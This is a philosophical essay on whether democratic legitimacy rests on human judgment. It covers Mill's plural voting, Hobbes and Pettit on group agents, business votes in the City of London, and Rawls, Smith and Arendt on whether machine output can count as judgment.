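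For Locke and Kant, then, being human matters because humans can usually reason. But the argument's conclusion applies only to those subject to authority. It gives no share in a town's government to someone who lives elsewhere, however good their judgment, and it would give none to a machine in the same position.

### People whose judgment did not count

If political authority rests on the ability to judge, people can shut others out by denying that they have it. Aristotle says in Book I of the *Politics* that a slave has no power of deliberation, that a woman has it but without authority, and that a child's is undeveloped. Rousseau replied that slavery makes people slavish, so Aristotle had mistaken the effect for the cause. But Rousseau did not extend the vote to women.

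Defenders of property qualifications said similar things about the poor. In 1776 John Adams, later president of the United States, wrote that "very few Men, who have no Property, have any Judgment of their own". The English jurist William Blackstone had said that such people were thought to have no *will* of their own and would vote as someone else told them. Kant required a citizen to be an adult male and his own master. A wigmaker, who sold what he made, could therefore be a citizen, but a barber, who sold only his labour, could not.

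The worry about dependence was reasonable. A tenant might well vote as his landlord wished if the landlord could watch him vote and then evict him. But this is a better reason for a secret ballot, which Britain introduced in 1872, than for taking away the tenant's vote.

Some of the excluded replied that they did have the ability. In 1792, Mary Wollstonecraft asked who made man "the exclusive judge" if women share the gift of reason. Others denied that the amount of ability mattered. Sojourner Truth, who had escaped from slavery in New York, told a women's rights convention in 1851 that if a woman's intellect was a pint and a man's a quart, she should still have her pint full. Thomas Jefferson, although he enslaved hundreds of people, had argued earlier that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people.

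Wollstonecraft accepts the test of judgment and argues that women pass it. Truth suggests that a modest amount of understanding is enough, and that having more of it gives nobody a right to rule. Her view is safer, because someone has to administer a test of judgment and can apply it unfairly. Mississippi's 1890 constitution required voters to read a section of it, or to give a "reasonable interpretation" when someone read it to them. White registrars decided what was reasonable and used the rule to keep Black citizens from voting.

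This history is a problem for the view that legitimacy has always depended on human judgment. Even where the people's judgment counted, it was usually the judgment of a minority of the human beings who lived there. It is more attractive to say that every human being has a claim to a share in authority, however well or badly they judge, but this bases the claim on being human, or on being subject to the law, rather than on judgment.

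### Mill's extra votes

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted to include nearly everyone and still give better judgment more weight. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he says that almost everybody should have the vote except people on parish relief. He included women because he thought sex was no more relevant than height. But most voters would then be manual labourers, and he feared they would know too little about politics and would pass laws in their own class's interest.

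His remedy was plural voting, which would give education "the degree of superior influence due to it". In a pamphlet of 1859 he had suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled labourer, perhaps three for a foreman, and five or six for a lawyer, doctor or clergyman. Philosophers now call schemes like this epistocracy, which means rule by those who know more, or voting power weighted by knowledge.

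Mill added safeguards. Wealth alone would not earn anyone an extra vote, a poor man who could prove his intelligence would get the same extra votes as anyone else who qualified, and the educated would never have enough votes to outvote everyone else combined.

Occupation is a crude measure of political judgment, though. An employer may understand trade better than his workers and still be a bad judge of how long they should work, since he profits from a longer day. Mill worried that labourers would vote selfishly, but his scheme gives more votes to people who could be just as selfish.

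He also gives different reasons for the first vote and the extra ones. Everyone gets a first vote because the decisions affect them and because it is insulting to be left out. Only the extra votes depend on judging better. Someone who based authority on judgment alone would have reason to support the extra votes, since some people do judge better than others. But if good enough judgment is worth six votes, that person would need some further reason to deny them to a machine that judges as well as a lawyer does.

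From 1893 until after the First World War, Belgium gave some men a second or third vote based on their education, property or family. British university graduates could vote both at home and for a university's member of parliament until Parliament abolished the second vote in 1948.

### Article 21

In December of that year the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 21 gives everyone the right to take part in the government of their country, and its third paragraph says that "the will of the people shall be the basis of the authority of government". The people are to express this will in regular elections with "universal and equal suffrage", which rules out Mill's scheme.

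The article does not mention judgment. Article 1 describes human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience", but the Declaration does not make anyone's share in government depend on how well they use either. Someone who picks a candidate because she likes his voice has expressed her will, and her vote counts as much as that of a neighbour who spent a month reading the manifestos. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), which binds the states that have ratified it, also refers to the will of the electors.

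A defender of human judgment could reply that people who have not thought at all have little will to express, and that the "genuine" elections Article 21 calls for need voters who have thought at least a little. I think most of the Declaration's supporters would agree.

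## States and corporations as makers of judgments

Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights bases a government's authority on the will of the people, but a people is not a human being. Neither is a court or a bank, though people commonly speak as if courts make findings and banks make decisions. If such bodies make judgments of their own, people have been obeying non-human judgments for centuries, and it would be odd to reject a machine's ruling merely because no human being had reached it. This argument depends on how much of a court's or a state's judging its human members do.

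### Who acts for a bridge

Hobbes gave the classic account of how an organisation can act. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, he distinguishes a natural person, who speaks for himself, from an artificial person, who represents someone or something else. He took the word "person" from the theatre, where a persona was a mask. The representative is the "actor", and whoever owns the actor's words is the "author". If you authorise an agent to sell your house, the agent's signature binds you as your own would, but only within your instructions.

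Almost anything can have a representative. A rector can act for a church, a master for a hospital and an overseer for a bridge. But a bridge cannot authorise anyone, so the overseer's authority to maintain it must come from whoever owns or governs it. Hobbes thought that pagan gods could not authorise anyone either. They held property, as Demeter did at Eleusis, and officials acted in their names. But "an idol is nothing," he says, so the officials must have got their authority from the state. He made an exception for the God of the Bible, whom Moses represented.

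A state, unlike a bridge, has authors. In Hobbes's version of the social contract, everyone agrees with everyone else to authorise one man or one assembly to act for them all, and they submit "their judgements to his judgement". The crowd becomes a single person only because it has a single representative. According to chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, even those who voted against the sovereign must treat the sovereign's actions and judgments as their own.

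Hobbes calls the state an artificial man, but the judgment to which everyone submits is still that of a king or of the members of an assembly. His introduction says that man is both the material of the state and its maker. Hobbes also describes an overseer who acts for a bridge, but this example does not support letting a machine act for people by ruling on a town's dam, because the overseer is human. Hobbes did not consider whether people could authorise a machine as his subjects authorise a king.

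### Two ways of counting the same votes

Hobbes thought that the majority's view counts as the assembly's, because opposing votes cancel out and the remaining votes are unopposed. This works well for a single question. But when the answer to one question depends on the answers to others, majority voting can make an assembly contradict itself.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts and called it the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* uses one of their examples, in which three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

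| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the judges has made a mistake in logic. If they vote on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results, he loses, although only the first judge thinks he should. The results differ because a different majority supports each premise and only one judge belongs to both. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) point out that in such cases the court's choice of voting method determines who wins.

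Pettit has another example in which the group reaches a conclusion that every member rejects. Three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss. Each doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each condition has two votes in its favour. If the chair takes a vote on each condition and derives the decision from the results, the company gives up the pay rise against the wishes of all its owners.

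Pettit argues that voting only on conclusions does not solve the problem, because a group's past conclusions become premises for its later decisions. Suppose that a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, a majority may also want to spend more on everything else. Even if each member has a consistent budget in mind, the party can end up promising something it cannot pay for. Pettit calls this wider problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' views on every issue or make sure its own views are consistent, but it cannot be certain of doing both.

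A cleverer voting rule would not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can meet all of these conditions when the issues are connected in this way:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual opinions.
- It treats all members alike.
- It settles each issue by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that issue.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers.

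### Did anyone judge?

Pettit argues that a group with a purpose has to keep its judgments consistent, or it will neither achieve much nor be taken seriously, so it must sometimes overrule what most of its members think. Such a group forms judgments and intentions, acts on them and revises them when the evidence changes. We expect the same of anything that has beliefs, and Pettit sees no good reason to deny that the group has them. Philosophers call it a group agent. Pettit also calls it a person, since it commits itself to its views and others can hold it to them, though he admits that such persons are "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". Christian List and Pettit developed the case in a 2011 book. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* identifies the discursive dilemma as central to their claim that groups are autonomous from their members.

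Many real groups are less consistent. Some parties promise both lower taxes and higher spending, and some of these win elections. Robert Sugden's review of the book, *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), discusses this question. Pettit allows that a group may tolerate an occasional inconsistency, but thinks it cannot do so regularly. Courts can also avoid the premise-based result. American appeal judges usually vote on the outcome, so most of them think the ruling is correct. Binding decisions that nobody agrees with are therefore possible, but probably not common.

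The workers' decision is still a non-human judgment in the sense that it belongs to the company and to no human being. But human beings weighed how serious the danger was, whether the protection would work and what they could afford. Only the last step, from three majorities to a decision, happened without them, and it was a simple calculation.

The workers presumably also accept that the company should follow the procedure they agreed on. Each can think "we ought to do this, given how we voted" while thinking "this is a bad idea". The first thought is also a human judgment, and it explains why the decision binds people who dislike it.

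Pettit would accept much of this. He says that a group cannot exist without members, and that copying all the members' judgments, along with their readiness to follow the procedure, would also copy the group's judgments. He also gives human beings priority. When a member has to act for the group, she decides, as an individual, whether to put its aims ahead of her own.

Even so, the example refutes a simple objection to machine judgment. Anyone who says that a decision binds us only if some human believes it is right must also reject the workers' decision. A more careful objector would say that humans must have weighed the considerations behind a decision, and the workers did.

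### Robots made of people

In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) argues that people built powerful artificial agents long before computers. These agents are modern states, which date from the seventeenth century, and modern corporations, which came later. He thinks they resemble machines because they can work regardless of who staffs them and people can copy their design from one country to another. Denmark and South Korea, for example, are both prosperous but have little else in common. Futurists use "the Singularity" for a predicted transformation of human life by AI. Runciman uses "the First Singularity" for the growth in wealth and life expectancy that states and corporations helped to bring about.

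If Runciman is right, we have lived for centuries under agents that are much stronger than us and have no conscience. But his comparison concerns action more than judgment. A thermostat turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing, and Runciman thinks groups can likewise act without thinking. The historian George Dyson read Hobbes's state as a kind of artificial intelligence spread across many people. Runciman disagrees, because Hobbes never says the state has an intelligence of its own. Hobbes thought crowds were usually stupider than their members, and he wanted a state that would work even under a foolish ruler.

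Runciman says that a state's decisions are recognisably human but their consequences are superhuman in scale. The history he describes therefore gives us much experience with inhuman power, but far less with inhuman judgment. He also says that states and corporations have never entirely escaped their human make-up, and he worries that thinking machines might allow them to. That worry would make little sense if the people inside a state made no difference to how it decides.

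### Votes for companies

Companies have something close to a vote in the City of London, the old financial district, which has its own local council. The BBC's *The City* reports about 6,800 residents and more than 650,000 people who work there but live elsewhere. Under the *City of London (Ward Elections) Act 2002*, a firm or other organisation that occupies premises in the City can appoint voters, and the number depends on how many people work at those premises.

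An organisation with nine or fewer workers can appoint one voter. One with up to 50 can appoint a voter for every five workers, and a larger one can appoint ten voters plus one for every 50 workers beyond the first 50. A firm with 50 staff can therefore appoint ten voters, while a firm with 5,000 can appoint 109, so small firms get far more voters per worker. City Matters' *Central London residents warn against giving them less of a say* reports that in 2023/24 there were 13,748 employee voters and 6,475 resident voters, which means businesses chose about two-thirds of the electorate.

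The voters that organisations appoint are people, though. Under the Act, an appointed voter must normally have worked mainly in the City, and for the organisation appointing her, throughout the previous year. An organisation that appoints more than one voter must reflect the make-up of its workforce as far as is reasonably practicable. An employer might still prefer staff who share its views, but the ballot is secret, so a cashier appointed by a bank can vote for a candidate its directors oppose.

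A bank that appoints a cashier as a voter influences the election by choosing who votes, but the cashier still decides how to vote. An equivalent arrangement for an AI system would let it choose some of the human voters without becoming a voter itself, which would be a strange power to give a machine.

### A system with no members

An AI system has no cashiers or judges inside it. Its judgments arguably still depend on human ones to some extent, because large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that generate text, learn from an enormous quantity of human writing and often from people's ratings of their answers. But the people who wrote those texts were not considering the contract in front of the court, as all three judges were, and the losing side can ask each judge why they voted as they did.

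A statute seems like a better comparison, though a living person still has to interpret its words and decide how they apply. Those words may still determine the outcome of the case, even if the legislators who wrote them died a century ago and never considered this contract either.

In *Truth, text, and technology* (2026), Katrin Becker draws on legal and cultural theory to argue that institutions rest on two kinds of author. The fictional author is a symbolic figure, such as God, the People or the State, whose authority makes the institution legitimate. Human authors read, write and reinterpret the texts by which the institution works. German courts, for example, issue their judgments "in the name of the people", but the judges discuss the case and can be criticised for what they write.

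Hobbes would have disliked the phrase "fictional author", since he thought that only someone who can authorise an action can be its author. But Becker's distinction exposes a gap in the argument from states and corporations, because accepting a non-human source of authority does not commit anyone to accepting a non-human judge. The People and the State are not human beings, and neither were the gods who once had the same role, but human beings have usually spoken and written for all of them.

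Becker concludes that institutions should keep LLMs to auxiliary tasks. She argues against the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who welcome writing by humans and machines together. She fears that people will treat a machine's output as indisputable truth and lose the habit of reading critically. This is partly a prediction and could be wrong. A town could publish a machine's ruling on the dam and let the farmers challenge it before a human judge, who would then have to interpret it. Her argument is much stronger against a machine whose rulings are final.

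One might also object that law needs an author who meant something by it. *The Death of the Legal Author* says that people often consider an identifiable author's intention necessary for making and interpreting law, and argues that LLMs produce legal texts without any intention. This requirement is awkward to apply to parliaments, because three hundred members can vote for a bill for three hundred different reasons, and it is hard to say which reason is the intention behind the law.

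Pettit's theory offers a solution, because he holds that a group organised in the right way has intentions of its own. He denies that intentions require a specially mental material, and points out that brain tissue is not obviously mental. If he is right, being made of silicon should not prevent a machine from having intentions either. But part of his defence of group agents is harder to apply to machines. Some philosophers hold that nothing can have beliefs about a definite subject without the right history, such as natural selection or training. Pettit replies that a group's judgments are about something definite because its members express them in words that already have a meaning. A machine has no such members, so its defenders need another explanation of how its words come to be about the dam.

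## The claim that democracy rests on human cognitive labour

The three workers in Pettit's example had to think about the danger of electrocution before anyone could count their votes. A democracy requires similar thinking from millions of people, who read about candidates, argue over taxes, sit on juries and decide how to vote. Political institutions use this cognitive labour, which is the work of informing oneself, reasoning, arguing and deciding.

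The claim is that democratic government, and its right to rule, depend on human beings doing this work. Hardly anyone puts it in those words, so it is best treated as a reconstruction of what several writers seem to assume. "Depend" could mean at least three things:

- Dependence: rulers shared power with the people because they needed the people's work and thought.
- Equal capacity: equal votes are fair because citizens can think about public questions roughly equally well.
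- Metaphysical: only a human mind can produce whatever makes a decision legitimate.

Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

### Writers who come close

Rost (2026) comes closest to making this claim in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. He argues that theories of government presuppose "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Rawls wants citizens to be able to follow the reasons officials give them. Pettit, in his work on freedom, wants them to be able to tell when a government is interfering with them arbitrarily. Raz's account of authority works only if subjects can check how well an authority has done. Rost thinks nobody examined the assumption because it had always held.

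These theories may require less than Rost says. A patient can check a surgeon's record without being able to operate. A ruler with a very strange mind could meet Rawls's standard by giving reasons that people could follow, while a human official who refused to explain himself would fail it.

Palfrey (2026), who runs the MacArthur Foundation, presents a more popular form of the idea in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*. Palfrey says popular sovereignty rests on the principle that each of us can compare candidates or proposals and reach an informed conclusion. People must be able enough to do this, but they need not be equally able. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a chapter by Ahn and colleagues as arguing that democracy must remain a human practice of judgment and shared decision-making.

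Other writers say that democracy needs its citizens' thinking in order to work well. Landemore, in *Democratic Reason*, argues that open deliberation and majority rule turn citizens' modest contributions into better decisions than any small ruling group could make. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *Cognitive Democracy*, compare democracy with markets and hierarchies by how well each solves complex problems. *Human-AI Political Symbiosis* warns that digital technology could undermine citizens' political competence and therefore the legitimacy of democratic procedures. Arguments about performance cannot show that the thinkers must be human, because a machine that solved the problems better would pass the same test. The "division of epistemic labor" concerns a different question, how citizens and experts should share the work, as *The Division of epistemic labor in democracy* explains.

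Some people doubt that democracy is mainly about thinking. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* describes real democracy as a struggle over power and resources that can, with luck, stay peaceful and produce some good policies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* complains that theorists idealise what citizens can contribute. Jakobson writes in *Will AI turn voters into livestock?* that democracy is based on people's right to decide what kind of society they want, and that their decisions are not always rational. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) traces legitimacy to informed consent, which takes some thought but not much skill. On all these views, people who think badly about politics could still have a claim to a share of power.

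### Rulers who needed their subjects

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how governments depend on people. It warns that people could gradually lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any machine seizing power. People influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems cannot run without them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and it has to keep enough of them willing. If AI systems did this work, officials would lose a practical reason to care what anyone else wanted, and elections might become easier to ignore.

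The historical argument draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that European rulers needed money and men for their wars and had to bargain with the people who could supply them. Observatory's *Democracy Depends on Broad-Based Taxation* concludes that representation is a structural consequence of taxation, not a moral addition to it.

In Tilly's account, rulers needed people's money and physical service more than their thinking. The political scientist David Stasavage comes closer to the claim about cognitive labour. He argues that many early rulers governed with councils partly because only the people who farmed the land could tell them what it produced. Better maps and records later made it easier for officials to find this out themselves.

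Kulveit and colleagues also discuss rentier states, which fund themselves from oil or similar income and so have less need to tax their citizens. If the argument is right, such states should be less democratic. Many are, but Norway was a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, reported in 2011 finding no general tendency for oil and mineral income to produce dictatorship.

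People whose work is needed also have leverage only if they can refuse to do it. Athens depended on enslaved miners for its silver, but they had no vote. In 1918, after four years of war, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men aged 21 or over and to men aged 19 or over who had served, but not to women under 30, including those who had made shells. Leverage, campaigning and prejudice all help to explain who got the vote.

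The forecast that machines will replace human cognitive labour is less certain than the historical claim that democracy has depended on it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress could stall, or people could keep certain jobs for themselves.

If the prediction came true and people became useless to their government, they would still have a claim to a share in it. Kulveit and colleagues leave open what would happen to anyone's rights, saying in a footnote that they are not arguing about whether the systems they describe are ethical or just. A woman walking home with her wages has the same right to them on an empty street as on a busy one, though she is less likely to keep them on the empty street. Similarly, a bedridden man who pays no income tax and will never be a soldier still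 has his vote, though he has little to bargain with.

If officials could ignore an election without consequences, the people would lose the protection of their right and would no longer be taking part in decisions in any real sense. The government's position could change more, because a defender of democratic procedure would say that it had lost its right to rule. This is a serious reason to keep people powerful by some other means, such as courts that officials obey or soldiers who can refuse an order. It does not show that a law is rightful only if human beings thought of it.

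### Lovén on abundant judgment

Lauri Lovén (2026), a computing researcher at the University of Oulu in Finland, connects voting to thinking more directly in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*. He starts from economic history, arguing that each technological revolution makes a scarce resource abundant and that societies rebuild their institutions around the change. Agriculture made food abundant, and land tenure became central. Industry made mechanical power abundant, and capital and wage labour followed.

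Lovén thinks the usual view among people who apply this idea to AI is out of date. They say that AI makes prediction cheap and leaves judgment scarce. For example, a model forecasts which borrowers will repay, and a banker decides how much risk to take. But a model that ranks job applications, drafts a diagnosis or composes a legal brief already produces what Lovén calls "competent-looking judgment", and each additional ranking, diagnosis or brief costs almost nothing.

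He argues that this is a bigger change for institutions than cheap food or cheap power was, because judgment is what institutions make. Courts produce legal judgments, licensing bodies produce judgments of competence, and legislatures produce collective ones. AI therefore competes with them to do the same job. Lovén says that four things institutions used to get for free then become scarce:

- Verified signal: a polished report used to be some evidence that a competent person had written it. Now someone has to check the contents.
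- Legitimacy: Lovén means the social authority to call a judgment authoritative, which is perceived legitimacy. He treats it as a shared stock that grows when rulings match reality and shrinks when, say, a court issues AI-drafted rulings that nobody has verified.
- Authentic provenance: this is a record of which model produced a claim, what data and instructions it used, and which people shaped the result.
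- Integration capacity: this is how much of its judging an institution can hand over to AI while the people it serves still accept its rulings as authoritative.

Lovén presents integration capacity as the new idea among the four. Suppose a town lets a machine decide appeals against parking fines, then school places, then which farms should make way for a dam. At some point the residents may stop accepting the council's rulings, perhaps even those made by a person. More computing power would not help, because the limit is what the residents will tolerate. Lovén suggests tracking how often people dissent and how many choose a human-only service when offered one. The second measure could mislead, since people might put up with the machine only because its queue is shorter.

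Lovén calls his article an opinion, and it contains no data. He does not measure any community's integration capacity or show that an institution has exceeded it. The phrase "competent-looking" leaves open whether machines judge at all. Even an accurate measure of what people tolerate would show only perceived legitimacy, because a community can tolerate more than it should.

### Equal votes for unequal voters

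According to Lovén, "one person, one vote" is based on the claim that citizens bring roughly equal cognitive capacity to a collective decision, which makes it fair and feasible to weigh their votes equally. In the industrial age, a factory owner had far more machinery than his workers, but it did not make him think any better. Lovén argues that a citizen's capacity now depends on which model she can run, who trained it and on whose data. He wants governments to treat computing power and access to models as public infrastructure.

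The history does not fit this claim very well. Rich people have always been able to buy tutors, books and legal advice. Mill assumed that some voters judged much better than others, and equal suffrage prevailed over his proposal for plural voting without anyone disproving that assumption.

Equal votes do not need equal ability, and Rawls gives a good explanation of why. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks how people can be equals when they differ in the abilities that are supposed to make them equal. He answers with the idea of a range property, such as being inside a circle. Some points are nearer the centre than others, but all of them are equally inside. He thinks that everyone with a certain minimum capacity for moral personality has an equal claim to justice, and that differences above the minimum do not count.

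The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron develops the idea in *One Another's Equals* (2017). He uses "basic equality" to mean that all human beings have the same standing, so that anyone deciding about pay, for example, has to take everyone's interests seriously. This is more fundamental than a goal such as equal pay. Waldron bases it on several abilities, including reason and moral agency, which people have to different degrees within a range.

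The philosopher Richard Arneson asks why, if an ability matters enough to qualify someone for inclusion, having more of it should make no further difference. An examiner gives the same driving licence to a flawless driver and to one who barely passed, but a hospital gives the hardest operations to its best surgeon. Anyone who defends equal votes by appeal to such an ability has to show that voting is more like driving than surgery in this respect.

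Ian Carter, another philosopher, answers that respecting people means declining to measure their abilities once they have passed the threshold. In *Democracy, Public Equality and Modern State*, Christiano (2015) discusses his view that democracy rests on public equality, which requires institutions to treat people as equals in a way that those people can recognise. Giving graduates an extra vote would fail this test because it would publicly treat everyone else's judgment as counting for less. Mississippi's registrars are a further reason for caution, because someone would have to measure people's abilities.

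Rawls did not think the range property settled whether votes should be equal. He allowed that plural voting could be perfectly just if the people with extra votes were wiser and governed for the common good, as passengers may trust a captain who knows the route and also wants to arrive safely. So the range property shows that equal voting can be fair among people of unequal ability, but the case for equal voting also needs something like public equality or distrust of the examiners.

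But Lovén's remedy does not depend on his premise. Rawls also held that citizens with similar talents and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy, whatever their wealth. If a construction firm can use a model to write a hundred expert submissions in favour of the dam overnight, and the farmers cannot afford one, the farmers do not get an equal hearing even though they have equal votes. Public access to good models might help them.

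### A Catholic and a materialist at the polls

Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* comes close to the metaphysical version when it warns against surrendering collective judgment to systems that, "by design, cannot acknowledge our dignity". That version also requires the claims that a decision is legitimate only if it comes from a mind that can acknowledge dignity, and that only human minds can.

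Palfrey argues instead that questions such as how to balance surveillance against liberty require human judgment, partly because they have no single solution. This does not follow, since a machine might give one of several good answers. But the lack of a single solution does mean that nobody could check the answer as a mathematician checks a proof, so it matters a great deal who chooses. The people affected have a strong claim to choose because they will live under the surveillance, not because of the nature of their minds.

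In "Justice as Fairness: Political not Metaphysical" (1985), Rawls tries to avoid all metaphysical premises. He argues that citizens of a free society will keep disagreeing about religion and philosophy, so their shared institutions should not rest on one side's answers. He therefore takes his idea of the citizen as free and equal from the public culture of constitutional democracies. That idea describes a person's role in political life and leaves open what a person ultimately is.

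A Catholic may believe that she reasons with an immortal soul, while her materialist neighbour believes that he reasons only with neurons. Both can support equal votes and a secret ballot without settling this disagreement. If democracy depended on the metaphysical premise, one of them might have to give up either their support for democracy or their theory of the mind.

A state can refuse someone a vote without assuming that democracy rests on human cognitive labour. Denmark does not let Canadian tourists vote in its parliamentary elections, and this does not imply that Canadians lack judgment.

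The metaphysical premise may be true, but anyone who wants to base a democracy's laws on it has to persuade many citizens who reasonably doubt it. The premise is also unnecessary for defending human voting.

### What Rawls took for granted

Rawls may have been neutral only between theories of human beings. In a footnote to the 1985 essay, he admits that his view might have metaphysical presuppositions, but says they would be too general to favour Descartes over Leibniz or Kant, or a materialist over an idealist. Those philosophers disagreed about what persons are, but mostly agreed about which of the beings around them were persons. A machine that asked for a vote would divide them. A Catholic might say that it could not be a citizen because it had no soul, while a materialist might see no reason why a machine made of silicon could not think. Any law on whether machines may vote would then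 seem to favour one side.

Much of the rest of Rawls's theory also fits human lives closely. He describes a person as someone who can be a fully cooperating member of society over a complete life. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he imagines, as a simplification, a society that people enter only by birth and leave only by death. He also sets out "circumstances of justice", the normal conditions that make cooperation possible and necessary. One is that people's powers are similar enough that nobody can dominate all the rest.

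*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that this rough equality depends on the familiar facts that people are vulnerable, die, and cannot be in two places at once. Even a modest AI system with broadly human abilities might easily split into sub-agents and last indefinitely. One response, which the paper calls *Rethink*, is to accept that the broadly empirical assumptions behind political liberalism would no longer hold in a society that included artificial persons.

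This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply Rawls's theory unchanged. But his assumptions are about bodies, lifespans and power, and none of them implies that only a human mind can make a decision legitimate. According to *Artificial Persons*, rough equality explains why self-interested people should accept the demands of justice. A being that did not need anyone's cooperation would lack that reason, as a ruler with enough oil does, but that would not mean other people had lost their claims against it. Martha Nussbaum made a related objection to Rawls in 2006. She argued that the assumption of rough equality leaves out people with severe disabilities, who have claims of justice whether or not anyone profits from cooperating with them.

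A machine's claim to a vote is still a difficulty, because election law has to specify who can register. The Catholic and the materialist might both accept, for instance, a rule that voters must live under the laws they help to make and bear the consequences. That rule would exclude a system that loses nothing if the dam bursts, without requiring a ruling on whether it has a mind. They would find it much harder to agree about a machine that did have something to lose.

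## Whether a machine's output can count as a judgment

Catholics and materialists may never agree on whether a machine has a mind, but they might still agree on whether it can judge, if judging only means reaching a conclusion by weighing considerations. If machines cannot judge, a town that lets one decide what to do about its dam has removed judgment from the decision, as it would by tossing a coin. Anyone who thinks legitimate decisions require judgment would then have to object, however good the machine's record was.

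### Smith on reckoning

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argues in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that today's AI systems do not judge. He defines judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". He calls what AI systems do "reckoning", which means manipulating representations without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. For example, a reckoning system could accurately predict when a river will flood without understanding that there is a river.

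Smith thinks that a system capable of judgment would have to:

- direct its thought at the world itself
- distinguish things from its own representations of them
- distinguish what is actual from what is merely possible and what is impossible
- care about these differences, because it grasps that something is at stake.

He doubts that any current approach to AI will produce a system that can do all this, though he does not say that only human beings could. Until an approach succeeds, he would use AI systems only where people are prepared to take responsibility for every category, inference and piece of data involved.

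Human beings often fall short of this standard too. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Virginia removed a judge who had, among other things, tossed a coin to decide which parent would have a child at Christmas. Smith admits that judgment is an ideal that nobody meets all the time. He could add that the judge had the capacity for judgment, but the judge did not use it, so the parents did not get a judgment. If we want decisions to be made with judgment, we need to know how often people exercise that capacity and how much worse a machine's decisions would be.

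Some of Smith's requirements are also easier to test than others. An engineer could feed the machine readings from a broken river gauge and check whether it flags that they don't fit the rainfall and requests another source. A machine that did this reliably would be treating its data as something that can be wrong about the river.

Caring is harder to test, and it is less obvious why a judge needs it. Courts disqualify judges with a stake in a case, but Smith means a concern for getting things right, which is valuable because people who have it look for mistakes nobody told them to look for. If a machine looked just as persistently, its rulings might be no worse. The farmers might still mind that it did not care what happened to them, but that complaint is about how the town treated them, and it would be fair even if the machine could judge.

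Not everyone accepts the contrast between calculation and judgment. Hobbes wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning". A utilitarian thinks the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, which one could in principle work out without caring about anybody. People also thought more highly of calculation before machines could do it. In the eighteenth century, feats of mental arithmetic were a mark of genius, and Condorcet held that calculation was the basis of all thought. This change in attitude is a reason to be suspicious of any definition that puts judgment just beyond what machines can currently do, although people may have learned that arithmetic takes less intelligence than they had supposed.

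### Kant and Arendt on other people's standpoints

Kant gave a different reason for thinking that judgment cannot be mechanical. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he pointed out that knowing a rule is not enough to know when to apply it. A second rule for applying the first would need a third, and so on, so at some point you have to see that the case fits. Kant thought people could practise this skill but not learn it from instructions, so a doctor or a judge can know all the rules and still misapply them.

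This is a good argument against a machine that works through a list of rules someone wrote for the task. But large language models learn mostly from examples, which Kant himself called the "go-cart" of judgment, after the frame that helped small children learn to walk. The models run on exact arithmetic, but brains presumably obey exact physical laws, and we don't conclude from this that people can't judge.

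The political theorist Hannah Arendt drew on Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), which is largely about beauty. Kant says there that we should think from the standpoint of everyone else, and Arendt took this as a description of political judgment. She called it training the imagination to "go visiting". Someone who looks at a slum, for instance, should imagine how she would feel if she had to live there. Her conclusion may differ from the residents', since years of hopelessness may have dulled them to how bad it is.

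A language model can do part of this easily. Asked about the dam, it will describe how things look to a farmer, to a shopkeeper whose cellar floods and to a taxpayer who lives uphill. Its idea of the farmer may be a stereotype, and so may a councillor's, but the councillor can go and talk to one. People can also fail badly at this, as Arendt saw when she reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. She was struck by his inability to think from anyone else's standpoint. Coeckelbergh, who applies her ideas to AI, accepts that political judgment in Arendt's sense is rare.

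A machine's lack of feeling would not settle the matter, because Arendt denied that visiting is a kind of empathy. "Truth and Politics" (1967) describes it as thinking in one's own identity from a place where one is not. A machine probably does not have an identity of its own in this sense, though if the purpose of visiting is to escape one's private interests, it might be better to have none. But Arendt also thought that people who judge are asking for the agreement of others with whom they share a world and must go on living. A machine does not belong to such a community. However, a Canadian tourist in Denmark can judge Danish politics without belonging to the community there, so not belonging seems to be an objection to giving the machine a say more than to calling its conclusions judgments.

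### Politics under uncertainty

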